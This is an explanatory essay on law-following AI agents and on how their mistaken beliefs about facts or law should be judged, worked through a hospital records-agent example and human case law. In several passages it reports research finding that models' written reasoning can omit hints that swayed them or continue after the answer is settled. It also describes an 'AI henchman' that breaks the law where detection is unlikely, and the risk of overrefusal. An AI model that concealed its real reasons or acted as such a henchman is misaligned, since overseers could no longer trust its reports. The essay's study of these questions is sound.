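# Mistakes of fact and law by AI agents: when acting on a false but reasonable belief counts as following the law

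## Law-following AI and the two kinds of mistake

Law-following AI is a proposal that developers build AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when the people they work for order those actions. An AI agent here means a system that acts through a computer as well as producing text. It opens files, sends messages, fills in forms and makes payments on someone's behalf. Lawyers call the person an agent acts for its "principal", and writers on AI use the same term.

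A law-following AI agent can still do something the law forbids if it is mistaken about the facts or the law. For example, it may believe that a patient signed a consent form when she did not, or that the law doesn't require a form. Whoever investigates the incident then has to decide whether the agent followed the law. The decision depends on how far a false belief counts in the agent's favour. Human law has dealt with mistaken people for centuries, and it treats their false beliefs in more than one way.

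### The proposal

Four legal scholars, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and two colleagues, gave the standard statement of the idea in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They start from a loyal agent, one that consistently acts for its principal's benefit and according to the principal's instructions. Its developer must still choose how the agent behaves when an instruction, or the easiest way of carrying it out, would break the law. A law-following agent refuses to break the law. An "AI henchman", as they call the alternative, treats legal penalties as harms to its principal and breaks the law when the benefit looks larger than the harm. A henchman would still obey many laws, since lawsuits and prosecutions are bad for principals, but it would obey less where detection was unlikely.

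Under the proposal, the law would place duties directly on AI agents, about as broad as those it places on people. It would also require those who build or deploy agents, at least in high-stakes settings, to design them to meet those duties. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) later restated the proposal in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, making explicit that an agent should refuse both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. This matters for the study of mistakes because an agent can easily break a rule while doing a legitimate job.

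O'Keefe and colleagues qualify this claim. They care most about central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence and battery), and they are unsure which other laws should bind an agent. They are also open to letting an agent sometimes take an action that may turn out to be illegal.

Earlier writers mostly pictured programmers translating a small number of rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this picture is out of date, because language models can read statutes and judgments as they stand and reason about them with some reliability. This ability makes the proposal more practical but also introduces the problem of mistakes. An agent that works from the text of the law has to establish the facts, find the relevant rule and apply it to those facts, and it can make a mistake at any of these steps, much as a human clerk can.

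O'Keefe and colleagues argue hardest for law-following AI when governments use the agents. Human officials who commit crimes on a superior's orders may go to prison, which gives them a reason to refuse that an AI agent lacks. Lawsuits also restrain the state less than they restrain a company, because immunity rules shield governments and many of their employees. In one of the paper's examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to cut off a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner has nobody to sue, because the agent is not a "person" who can be sued under the statute, the medical staff acted on a forged note, and the state is immune in the example.

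They also have a larger worry. Someone who wants to seize power unlawfully needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and some may refuse. AI henchmen would remove that obstacle. In a shorter essay, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) firmly demand law-following only from agents that exercise the government's most coercive domestic powers, such as surveillance, prosecution and incarceration. They take no strong view on how the law should treat agents that serve private principals. Participants in the 2025 workshop also treated the two cases differently. They disagreed about whether liability would be enough to keep private companies in check, but few disputed that it would deter a government's AI agents less than its human ones.

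### What it means for an AI to "break the law"

At present an AI agent cannot break the law in the strict sense, because it has no legal duties. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes AI as currently being property, with no rights or duties and so no direct liability. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) finds that wherever the law has ruled on the matter, it classes AI systems as objects of the law, not subjects. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan compare the sentence "AIs should follow the law" to "cows should follow the law". If a hospital's agent sends a file to the wrong person today, the hospital, and perhaps one of its employees, may have broken the law, but the agent has not.

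*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that AI agents, whatever their legal status, can do things that would be a crime or a civil wrong if a human did them. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) separates two ways of understanding the claim that an AI agent broke the law. On the actual approach, legislators change the law so that it imposes duties on AI agents. The agent becomes a "legal actor", an entity with duties but possibly no rights, and it can break a statute in the same sense that a human can. On the fictive approach, the law stays the same, and saying that an agent broke it is shorthand for saying that a human who did the same thing would have broken it.

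The fictive approach has several advantages. It needs no new legal category, and it probably matches what people mean when they say that a chatbot infringed a copyright. Lawyers already reason this way about people whom no court can try. For example, they can discuss whether the King of England acted lawfully by asking what would follow if he had no immunity. Some legislators have taken the same approach. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on using law to guide AI systems, quotes two recent state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both refer to conduct by an AI model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

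O'Keefe nevertheless prefers actual duties, at least in some cases, mainly because future agents may behave in ways that no human could. An agent might copy itself and hand tasks to the copies, talk to hundreds of people at once or erase part of its own memory, and a jury would struggle to decide how the law would treat a human who did that. Second, the comparison with a human doesn't work for new laws that apply only to AI agents, since a human cannot break them. Third, the rule that makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs applies only if the employee has committed a wrong, so extending it to AI agents requires that an agent be able to commit one. O'Keefe admits that courts could stretch the fiction to cover this last case.

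The idea of a legal actor without personhood has drawn two objections. O'Keefe and colleagues report in the workshop proceedings that some participants thought it would draw attention away from the companies that build the agents. Others thought it did not go far enough. They argued that a court might have to give an agent some rights, including rights that could support a defence, to judge fairly whether it violated a duty. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that this seems correct. Drawing on comparative law, Hernandez Delgado (2025) identifies an existing analogue of such a status in Spain in *The Law-Following AI Framework*.

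The point about defences bears on mistakes because a mistaken belief is one of the most common defences. Under the fictive approach, whether the human would have been guilty depends on what we imagine that human believed. A nurse who hands over a file knowing that the patient refused consent is in a different position from a nurse deceived by a good forgery. Anyone applying the fictive test must therefore decide whether the imagined human shares the agent's false belief, and whether every false belief supports a defence or only some do. Under the actual approach, a legislature or court faces the same decision when it defines the agent's duties.

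### The legal vocabulary

Lawyers use a few terms to sort these cases. Legal systems define some of them differently, but the following meanings are enough here.

| Term | Meaning | Human example |
|---|---|---|
| Offence element | One of the facts that must be present for a violation to occur | For theft, the bicycle must belong to someone else. |
| Mental element | The state of mind that a law requires for a violation | A thief means to keep the bicycle; a neighbour who borrows it for an hour does not. |
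| Justification | A reason that makes an otherwise forbidden act permissible | A hiker breaks into a locked cabin to survive a blizzard. |
| Excuse | A reason for not blaming someone for an act that remains wrong | A bank clerk opens the safe because a robber is threatening her child. |
| Mistake of fact | A false belief about the situation | A guest goes home in another guest's coat, thinking it is her own. |
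| Mistake of law | A false belief about what the law forbids, permits or requires | An angler keeps a small fish because he thinks there is no size limit. |

The Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute drafted for the US states, recognises four degrees of mental element, based on whether a person acts purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the first three depend on what was in the person's mind, such as a goal, an awareness of the facts or a conscious disregard of a risk. A court judges negligence against a standard of reasonable care, though it will often also consider what the person knew.

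A mistake of fact can help a defendant by removing the mental element. The guest who took the wrong coat never intended to take anyone else's property, so she did not commit theft. A mistake about a justification leaves the mental element in place. If a man hits a stranger because he wrongly thinks the stranger is about to stab him, he still meant to hit him, which satisfies the mental element of assault. His belief matters to whether he had a good enough reason. Lawyers call it a mistaken justification when a person acts on a false belief in facts that, if true, would have made the act permissible. Whether AI agents have states of mind is disputed, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how courts should establish them.

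### The case of the records agent

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to answer requests for medical records. The governing rule forbids releasing a patient's file without the patient's valid consent, unless release is necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm. The agent releases a file. The patient had not consented and nobody was in danger, so the rule forbade the release. The case has four variants, which differ in the agent's reason for releasing the file.

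- (a) The agent wrongly believes that the patient consented. A signed form is in her file, but it belongs to another patient with the same name.
- (b) The agent wrongly believes that there is an emergency. A caller says that he is a doctor, that the patient is lying unconscious in his emergency department and that she may die unless he learns which drugs she takes. She is in fact at home and well.
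- (c) The agent wrongly believes that the law permits release to any relative. The patient's brother asks for the file, and the agent knows that he is her brother, that she has not consented and that there is no emergency.
- (d) The brother asks for the file as before, but this time the health regulator has told the agent that release to relatives is permissible. The regulator was wrong.

Variants (a) and (b) are mistakes of fact. In (a) the mistake concerns an element of the offence, the absence of consent. In (b) the agent knows it has no consent but believes it has a justification for going ahead. Variants (c) and (d) are mistakes of law, since the agent gets every relevant fact right but misunderstands the rule. They differ only in where the false belief came from.

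The case is deliberately ordinary. If the hospital is private, its agent falls outside the setting where O'Keefe and colleagues argue most firmly for legal requirements. But an agent that opens tax files or applies for search warrants can also go wrong in all four ways.

### Three standards

An investigator could judge the records agent by any of three standards. Under the conduct standard, the agent followed the law only if its act was in fact lawful. Under the reasonable-belief standard, it followed the law if its act would have been lawful if the facts had been as it reasonably believed. The honest-belief standard is the same, except that the agent's belief need not be reasonable.

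It takes two versions of variant (b) to distinguish the three. In the careful version, the caller disguises his number as that of a real emergency department and knows the patient's date of birth and current treatment, and the agent checks all of this before sending the file. In the careless version, the same story arrives from a free email account with none of those details, and the agent believes it without checking.

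| Standard | Verdict on the careful version | Verdict on the careless version |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Broke the law | Broke the law |
| Reasonable belief | Followed the law | Broke the law |
| Honest belief | Followed the law | Followed the law |

The patient's loss of privacy is the same in all six cells.

Courts already apply more than one of these standards to people, sometimes to the same act. CASCAIDr's *Ashley & Another v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2017) summarises an English case in which a police officer, searching a flat, shot James Ashley dead within seconds of entering his bedroom. Ashley was naked and unarmed, and the room was dark. A criminal court acquitted the officer, and Ashley's father and son sued the police. The case reached the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, which considered three possible tests for a mistaken claim of self-defence, corresponding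 to the three standards above. According to the barristers' chambers 5RB, the court held that an honest belief in an imminent attack is enough for acquittal in a criminal case, while a defendant in a civil case must also show that the belief was reasonable. New Law Journal's *Ashley and others v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2008) adds that even a reasonable belief may not be enough in a civil claim, so English law left room for the strictest of the three standards without adopting it.

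The literature on law-following AI has not settled on one standard either. O'Keefe and colleagues write that a law-following agent refrains from actions that it "believes would violate" a law that binds it, which is close to an honest-belief test. Elsewhere they discuss a crime of making false statements in order to obtain property, and suggest that an agent follows that law if it never makes such statements, whatever its state of mind, which looks like a conduct test. They also tentatively propose a third test, under which an agent committed a crime if a reasonable person with the same information and cognitive capabilities would have expected the harm. None of these passages is about mistaken justifications, so it would be unfair to read them as rival answers to that question. But they do show how easily a drafter could write one of the three standards into a rule without meaning to choose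 it.

The standards can diverge in the same way in variant (a), but the rule's wording may prevent this. If the rule forbids only *knowingly* releasing a file without consent, an agent that was sure it had the patient's consent has not done what the rule forbids, so it complies even under the conduct standard. In variant (b), a mistaken belief in danger does not make the agent compliant under that standard, as long as the rule's exception depends on real danger rather than on a belief in danger. The choice between the standards, and the arguments for each, are therefore easiest to see in the case of a mistaken justification.

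Under all three standards, the agent broke the law in variants (c) and (d). Each standard applies the law correctly to a set of facts (the true ones, the ones the agent reasonably believed or the ones it actually believed). In both variants the agent has the facts right, so the three sets are the same, and on those facts the release was illegal. Anyone who thinks the agent in (d) deserves a better verdict than the agent in (c), because a regulator misled it, needs a further rule about mistakes of law. Part of that rule must cover how an agent should act when the law is unclear.

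## Finding out what the agent believed and what kind of mistake it made

An investigator cannot apply any of the three standards without knowing what the agent believed. The investigator then has to determine whether the false belief was about the facts or the law, and whether the rule requires a state of mind that the belief rules out. Many investigations should end at this last step, because an agent that lacked the required state of mind did not commit the violation and so needs no defence.

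### Establishing the belief

Some wrongful releases involve no false belief. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* (2017), a draft code with commentary, separates mistakes from accidents and from ignorance. Following the legal scholar Kenneth Simons, it defines an accident as bringing about a result without wanting or foreseeing it. A mistake is a false belief, and ignorance is the absence of any belief. A records agent that garbles an email address has had an accident. If it never looked for a consent form and formed no view about whether one existed, it was ignorant, and it cannot claim that it reasonably believed there was consent.

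O'Keefe and colleagues consider whether an AI agent can have beliefs at all, and answer that many of the mental states that matter in law are plausibly functional. An intention, for example, may consist largely of a plan or disposition to pursue some end, and software can have a disposition whether or not it has any inner experience. They also think lawmakers can set aside the metaphysical question and ask which way of attributing mental states best protects people. The law already does something similar with corporations, since courts attribute guilty states of mind to them despite long-standing philosophical objections.

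Participants in the 2025 workshop on law-following AI discussed two views of what such an attribution means. Realists try to find out the subject's actual mental state, as the subject experiences it. Interpretivists attribute whichever state best explains and predicts the subject's behaviour, an approach many associate with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. O'Keefe and colleagues report in the workshop proceedings that participants were evenly split in a poll about human subjects. For AI systems, most favoured some form of interpretivism, though many remained sceptical about attributing mental states to AI at all.

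The choice between realism and interpretivism about belief affects how an investigator would gather evidence. A realist needs evidence about the inside of the model and may conclude that there is no belief there to find. An interpretivist can run the agent again on the same request with the consent form removed from the file. If the agent now refuses, the belief that the patient consented is a good explanation of the original release. If it still releases the file, that explanation is doubtful. An investigator could not repeat a nurse's decision in this way. However, a model can respond differently to the same prompt on different runs, and a rerun shows how the agent tends to behave, which is only indirect evidence about one past occasion. It is still probably the best evidence available, but the hospital must have kept the exact inputs and the same version of the agent.

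#### Inputs and instructions

O'Keefe and colleagues list several kinds of evidence, beginning with what went into the system. They suggest that the law might treat an AI as "knowing" any information that someone gave it while it was running, and perhaps also information from fine-tuning (later training on a narrower set of examples) or facts that appeared often in the original training data. They compare this with the rule that a corporation has notice of what is in its own records.

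Such a rule would be easy to apply, because the investigator only has to read a log. But the log often contains the clue that the agent missed. In variant (a) of the records case, where the form in the file belongs to another patient with the same name, the form might show a date of birth that differs from the one in the file. Under the suggested rule the agent knew both dates, but it would have had to compare them to know that the form was the wrong one. If a drafter treats an agent as knowing everything it could have worked out from its inputs, a large share of honest mistakes will count as knowing violations. Inputs are better evidence of what an agent could have known than of what it did know. They can also rule out some claims. For example, an agent that never opened the consent folder did not rely on a form inside it.

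Instructions are more useful for establishing what the agent intended, because developers train these systems to follow them. If the hospital told its agent to release files only with consent, the agent was more likely trying to follow the law than if the hospital told it to clear the backlog by Friday whatever it took. An instruction can also be the source of the false belief, as when a clerk wrongly types "she has signed the form."

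#### Written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this text to a person's written explanation of what they were doing and why. If an agent writes that an action will have a certain result, that is good evidence that it knew this. The researchers are more cautious about inferring that an agent is innocent because its chain of thought contains no guilty thoughts.

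Experiments give reason for caution about treating a model's written reasoning as a record of what it believed. Researchers call a chain of thought "faithful" if it reflects how the model reached its answer. One common test of faithfulness puts a hint about the answer in the question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies in which models frequently used such a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Similarly, a hospital's agent might be swayed towards release by a request signed "Office of the Chief Executive" but mention only the consent form in its reasoning.

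*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) breaks faithfulness down into conditions that researchers can test separately. The written reasoning should be sufficient, meaning that it determines the answer; complete, meaning that it captures everything in the prompt that bore on the answer; and necessary, meaning that changing the reasoning changes the answer. The necessity test is meant to catch rationalisation, where the reasoning fits the answer but the model took the answer straight from the prompt. In the Chief Executive example, the danger for an investigator is incompleteness, because the letterhead may have influenced the agent's answer even if everything the agent wrote about the form is accurate.

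How much the text reveals also depends on how hard the task is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, on multiple-choice questions. They stopped each model at successive points in its reasoning and tried to predict its final answer in three ways. They used a "probe", a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity; they forced the model to answer immediately; and they had a second language model predict the answer from only the text so far.

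On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate early on, well before the reader of the text could tell what the model would choose. The model had in effect settled on its answer but kept writing as if it were still deliberating. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the three methods improved at more similar rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rose and how fast the reader's did was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions, where zero means they rose at the same rate. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions the reader's accuracy rose more slowly than the probe's. Visible changes of mind, such as backtracking, appeared almost only in responses where the probe also registered a large shift, which suggests that they reflected real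 uncertainty.

Earlier studies reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports earlier work in which faithfulness depended on the combination of the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. Checking for a form is an easy lookup, so the records agent may not need written reasoning to do it. If the pattern carries over from exam questions to office work, and it may not, the sentence "signed authorisation on file" may be weak evidence of what caused the release. A long passage reconciling three conflicting documents would deserve more trust.

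An investigator can test the agent's written reasoning instead of trusting it. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should train language models to be self-consistent, describes a method well suited to investigating an incident. The tester finds the factor that the model called decisive, changes that factor in a second prompt, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as its reasoning implied. If the agent wrote that it released the file because of the form, removing the form should stop the release, and changing the letterhead should make no difference.

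#### Looking inside the model

O'Keefe and colleagues hope that interpretability research, which tries to relate a model's internal computations to concepts that people understand, will eventually reveal whether a model foresaw a consequence or treated it as a reason to act. They cite the philosopher David Chalmers's idea of a "thought logging" system that would record a model's beliefs and desires over time. The probes in *Reasoning Theater* are a modest step in this direction, and their ability to contradict a model's own text is enough to make them valuable. But Boppana and colleagues trained them to pick one of four answers, and a hospital agent could hold any of an unlimited number of beliefs, such as "this form belongs to this patient." Somebody would have to build and check a probe for that belief, and using it would require access to the model's internals.

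For now, investigators will have to combine imperfect sources, roughly as O'Keefe and colleagues recommend. They would let judges and juries weigh instructions, habits of behaviour, patterns of reasoning, scientific evidence and the circumstances of the incident, much as the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes for corporate states of mind. The approach is sensible, but it gives a large advantage to whoever tells the best story. A written standard can reduce that advantage by requiring the investigator to state the alleged belief in a single sentence and say what the agent would have done differently without it.

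### Fact, law and legal status

A belief that a form has the patient's signature on it is about a fact, while a belief that relatives are allowed to see her file is about the law. Many of the beliefs an office agent acts on are harder to classify because they concern the legal status of a person or thing, such as who owns a laptop, whether a woman is the patient's guardian, or whether a permit is still valid. Whether these beliefs are true depends partly on what happened and partly on how the law applies to it.

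In the English case *R v Smith (David)* (1974), Smith rented a flat and, with his landlord's permission, installed some wiring, which he covered with his own panels and floorboards. When he moved out, he tore up the panels to recover the wiring. He did not know that the panels had legally become the landlord's once he fixed them in place. A jury convicted him of damaging property belonging to another, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. It held that someone who honestly believes the property is his own does not intend to damage another person's property, even if he has no good grounds for the belief. Smith's mistake was purely legal, but it helped him just as mistaking his neighbour's panels for his own would have.

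The U.S. Supreme Court reached a similar result for immigration status in *Rehaif v. United States* (2019). Hamid Rehaif came to the country on a student visa. His university dismissed him for poor grades and told him that his immigration status would end unless he transferred or left. He did neither, and later fired two guns at a shooting range. Federal law bars people who are in the country unlawfully from having guns, and punishes anyone who "knowingly violates" the ban. The trial judge told the jury that prosecutors did not have to prove that Rehaif knew he was in the country unlawfully. The Supreme Court disagreed and reversed the decision upholding his conviction.

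The government had argued that a person's immigration status is a question of law, and that ignorance of the law is no excuse. The Court replied that this maxim normally applies to a person who knows what he is doing but doesn't know that a statute forbids it, and not to a person who misunderstands what he is doing because he is wrong about some "collateral" legal matter. Rehaif therefore had a defense if he didn't know that he belonged to the group the gun ban covered, but not if he had merely never heard of the ban.

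Julio Marrero, a guard at a federal prison in Connecticut, made what looks like the same kind of mistake but lost his case. Police arrested him in a Manhattan club, where he was carrying a loaded pistol. New York exempted "peace officers" from its ban on carrying such weapons, and its definition of the term included officers of certain correctional institutions. Marrero thought the definition covered federal guards. In *People v. Marrero* (1987), New York's highest court held by four votes to three that it did not, and that his misreading was a mistake of law that gave him no defence. New York's statute on mistakes, reprinted in the course materials *Class 4*, protects a defendant whose mistake of fact means they lacked the state of mind the crime requires, but gives much less protection to one who misunderstands what the law prohibits.

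Both men were wrong about their own legal status and had guns that the law barred them from having, but they got different laws wrong. Simons's *Ignorance and Mistake of Criminal Law, Noncriminal Law, and Fact* (2012) distinguishes mistakes about the criminal law itself from mistakes about other law that the criminal law makes relevant, such as property law in a theft case or divorce law in a bigamy case. Smith was wrong about property law and Rehaif, if he was mistaken at all, about immigration law. Marrero was wrong about the reach of an exemption from the weapons ban he was accused of breaking.

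An investigator can identify the kind of mistake by asking what would have to be different for the agent's belief to be true. If only the events would have to be different, the agent made a mistake of fact. If the rule it is said to have broken would have to be different, it was mistaken about what that rule requires. If some other body of law would have to be different, it made a mistake about legal status.

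The records rule forbids release without the patient's *valid* consent, so applying it depends on the law of consent. Suppose the patient signed a form fourteen months ago, but the law makes such forms lapse after a year. An agent that misreads the date on the form makes a mistake of fact. One that reads the date correctly but thinks forms last until the patient withdraws them makes a mistake about legal status. In variant (c), by contrast, the agent thinks the law lets it release files to relatives, which would be true only if the records rule itself were different.

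The test does not always give a clear answer, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Liparota v. United States* (1985) shows. Frank Liparota, co-owner of a sandwich shop in Chicago, bought food stamps from an undercover agent for less than their face value, once paying $350 for $500 worth. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly" acquired food stamps in a manner that the statute or its regulations did not authorise. The government argued that Liparota only had to know he was acquiring food stamps. The Court required proof that he also knew the acquisition was unauthorised.

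The dissenting justices complained that this created a defence of mistake of law. The majority answered that a person charged with knowingly receiving stolen goods cannot plead that he did not know receiving them was a crime, but can plead that he did not know they were stolen. The Court thought the lack of authorisation played the same part in Liparota's case. The comparison is imperfect, because whether goods are stolen usually depends on what somebody did with them, while the food stamp rules alone determined what was authorised. If Liparota thought the rules allowed restaurants to buy stamps, he was wrong about the scheme he was accused of violating.

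The Court thought that either side's reading of "knowingly" fitted ordinary usage, so the wording of the offence did not settle the case. It required knowledge that the conduct was unauthorised because criminal law normally presumes a guilty state of mind, and because the government's reading would have made a broad range of innocent conduct criminal. It added that courts should resolve an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. None of these reasons depends on whether the lack of authorisation counts as fact or law, so an investigator cannot rely on that label alone. Whoever writes an offence can decide whether an agent must know that something is unauthorised, unlicensed or invalid to commit it.

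### Whether the mistake removes an element

The Model Penal Code reflects the same idea in section 2.04(1). Ignorance or a mistake "as to a matter of fact or law" is a defence if it negates the purpose, knowledge, belief, recklessness or negligence that an element of the offence requires, or if the law makes the resulting state of mind a defence. The word "defence" is a little misleading in the first rule, because a defendant who lacks the required mental state has not committed the offence. H2O's *Mistakes of Law*, part of an online casebook, points out that the language of mistake adds nothing here, because all that matters is whether the defendant had the mental element in the statute.

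Section 2.02(9) of the Code also limits the argument, because an offence does not require the person to know that the conduct is an offence, unless the law provides otherwise. An agent can therefore escape liability for knowingly damaging another's property if it misunderstands who owns the property, but not if it thinks that damaging other people's property is legal.

How demanding the mental element is determines which mistakes remove it. The table below restates this relationship from the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's draft code and commentary.

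| What the offence requires about the fact in question | Mistakes that defeat the charge |
|---|---|
| Purpose or knowledge | Any genuine mistake, reasonable or not |
| Recklessness | Any reasonable mistake, and an unreasonable one that the person did not make recklessly |
| Negligence | Any reasonable mistake, and an unreasonable one that the person made neither recklessly nor negligently |
| No mental element (strict liability) | None |

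A mistake is reckless if the person acts despite being aware of a substantial risk that the belief is false, and negligent if the person should have been aware of that risk but wasn't. Under the Model Penal Code, both recklessness and negligence require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so a small lapse in care may not be enough even for an offence of negligence.

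Under the top row of the table, even an unreasonable mistake can succeed as a defence. *Cheek v. United States* (1991) is the standard example. John Cheek, an airline pilot, stopped filing income tax returns and said he believed that wages were not income. He was charged with offences that required him to act "willfully", which the Supreme Court took to mean intentionally violating a legal duty he knew about. The trial judge had told the jury that only a reasonable belief could help him, but the Supreme Court held that a genuine belief was enough, however unreasonable. It rejected Cheek's other argument, that the tax laws were unconstitutional, because a person who argues this way knows what the law demands and disagrees with it.

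In *Ruan v. United States* (2022) the Court applied similar reasoning to doctors accused of illegally prescribing opioids. Federal law forbids knowingly or intentionally distributing these drugs "except as authorized". The Court held that once a doctor has produced evidence of being authorised, prosecutors must prove that the doctor knew the prescriptions were unauthorised or intended them to be. Proving that a reasonable doctor would have known is not enough.

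In both cases the Court observed that a jury may doubt whether anyone really held a very unreasonable belief. This safeguard works less well for AI agents. When an experienced pilot claims to think that wages are not income, the oddity of the belief is a reason to suspect that he is lying. But language models can make strange errors, such as reading a date backwards or confusing two people with the same name, without any motive. An investigator who treats every bizarre mistake as a pretence will often be wrong. Accepting every bizarre mistake as real is also risky, because it would reward developers for building agents that make them. Both risks are reasons to examine reruns and logs closely before accepting or rejecting a claimed belief.

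Lawmakers have other ways to deal with convenient beliefs. Under the Model Penal Code, a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. The D.C. draft would also treat a person as knowing a fact if he was reckless about it and failed to investigate for the purpose of avoiding criminal liability. Applying the D.C. rule to an AI agent would raise the question of whose purpose counts. To avoid liability, a hospital might configure its agent never to open the folder containing patients' refusals. The agent would then be sincerely ignorant, and a test of the agent's mental state alone would miss the hospital's purpose.

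The agent might also have broken a rule even if its belief had been true. Suppose it sends out one patient's file thinking the file is another's, and both patients had refused consent. The Model Penal Code denies the defence of mistake to a person who would have been guilty of another offence if the facts had been as he supposed, but it reduces the grade of the offence to that of the one he thought he was committing.

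States can change the general pattern by statute. *State of New Jersey v. Ronald Sexton*, a court decision on mistakes of fact, notes that a mistake under the Model Penal Code need not be reasonable unless the legislature has required only a minimal mental state. But New Jersey's statute refers to a defendant who "reasonably arrived at the conclusion underlying the mistake". An agent that works in several states could therefore face differently worded rules for the same mistake.

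Some offences have no mental element at all. The Model Penal Code allows this for "violations", its category of minor, non-criminal offences, and for offences in statutes outside the Code where the legislature plainly meant to impose absolute liability. Federal courts presume that an offence has a mental element even when the statute mentions none. According to the Supreme Court in *Rehaif*, they have typically made an exception for regulatory or "public welfare" laws that carry only minor penalties. Much of the law that applies to an office agent's daily work, such as rules on record-keeping, labelling, filing and privacy, may well fall into this category. Under those rules, a mistake about an element does not prevent the violation, so the choice between the three standards matters again.

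### Judging the act alone

Establishing an agent's beliefs is hard, and O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest that it may be possible to avoid doing so for many purposes. They give the example of a law against making false statements to obtain property, and say that an agent that never makes such statements complies with it whatever its state of mind. They add that lawmakers could write a separate criminal code for AI agents, in which offences leave out certain mental elements or replace them with objective substitutes.

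There is a good argument for a rule that looks at an agent's acts and not its beliefs. Someone who loses money because of an agent's false statement is no better off if the agent believed it. People also care less about an agent's guilt than a human's, since nobody is deciding whether to send the agent to prison. And engineers can test whether an agent follows a rule about acts before deployment, without first settling what the model believes.

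Problems arise when the forbidden act is something that people often do innocently. In *Liparota*, the Supreme Court considered what the food stamp statute would cover if people could break it without knowing that their conduct was unauthorised. A shopper would commit an offence by using stamps at a store that, unknown to her, charged stamp users more. So would a person who received someone else's stamps in the post because of an administrative error. He would "possess" them on opening the envelope, "alter" them by tearing them up and "transfer" them by throwing them away. The Court was reluctant to believe that Congress had meant to make such people criminals.

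A similar list is easy to write for AI agents. An assistant that sorts email receives an attachment containing stolen trade secrets. A purchasing agent buys a laptop from a thief whose shop looks legitimate. An agent preparing a grant application repeats a false figure that its principal's accountant supplied. Judged by their acts alone, these agents have received stolen secrets, acquired stolen goods and made a false statement to obtain money. A human clerk who did any of these things without knowing the relevant fact would have committed no crime under laws that require knowledge.

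Counting these as violations would damage the standard. An agent's record would be hard to interpret, because an agent that bought a stolen laptop from an honest-looking shop would have the same entry as one that went looking for stolen laptops. It would also push developers towards agents that refuse to buy, forward or repeat anything they cannot verify. An agent that can never be completely sure who owns a laptop can be certain of not buying a stolen one only if it never buys any. O'Keefe and colleagues report in the workshop proceedings that developers already have to avoid "overrefusal", where a system turns down requests for no gain in safety.

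Looking at the act alone can also let an agent off too lightly. Suppose the records agent wants to satisfy a demanding insurer and submits a consent form it believes is forged, but the form is genuine. The patient did consent, so the release was lawful and the agent has a clean record. Anyone responsible for the agent would want to know that it was willing to use a forgery, and only an inquiry into its beliefs would reveal this. A rule without the mental element would also have to forbid both stealing a neighbour's bicycle and borrowing it, or forbid neither.

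O'Keefe and colleagues' other test is whether a reasonable person in the agent's position would have expected the harm. This avoids the worst of these results, since the purchasing agent would pass if nothing about the shop looked suspicious. But the test no longer concerns the act alone. It amounts to an offence of negligence, and it would replace the mental element of every crime that now requires knowledge or purpose. An agent in Smith's position would commit criminal damage if it was careless about who owned the panels, although Smith himself would not. Lawmakers may have reasons to hold AI agents to that stricter rule, and agents could at least follow it. But lawmakers should adopt it openly as a new duty for machines, because an agent that breaks it may have done nothing that would be illegal for a human.

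Engineers and regulators can still use the act by itself to find cases to investigate. A hospital can search its logs for every release without valid consent and open an inquiry into each one, but it can't decide from the search alone how those inquiries should end.

### The misfiled consent form

We can now apply all the steps to variant (a) of the records case. An insurer asks for a patient's file. The agent finds a signed release form, writes "signed authorisation on file" and sends the file. But the form belongs to another patient with the same name, and the date of birth on it is different.

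The investigator starts with the hypothesis that the agent believed this patient had signed this form. The log shows that the agent opened the form before releasing the file, so it could have believed this. The agent's one line of reasoning supports the hypothesis, but it is weak evidence because the lookup was so easy. The investigator therefore reruns the agent many times, changing one detail at a time. Suppose the agent refuses whenever the form is missing or a note points out that the two dates of birth do not match, but still releases the file when the request comes from a different insurer. The best explanation is then that it relied on the form and did not notice the mismatch. If the original reasoning had included the line "dates of birth differ, probably a typing error", the investigator would instead conclude that the agent saw the risk and went ahead.

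In this case, the agent's error is easy to classify as a mistake of fact. For its belief to be true, a different person would have to have signed the form, but the records rule and the law of consent would not have to change.

Whether the agent broke the rule then depends on the mental state the rule requires. If the rule forbids *knowingly* releasing a file without consent, the agent did not violate it, even if its failure to compare the dates was inexcusable. If the rule requires recklessness, the agent violated it only if it noticed the mismatch and ignored the risk. If the rule requires only negligence, the investigator must decide whether the agent should have noticed the mismatch and whether missing it was a serious enough failure.

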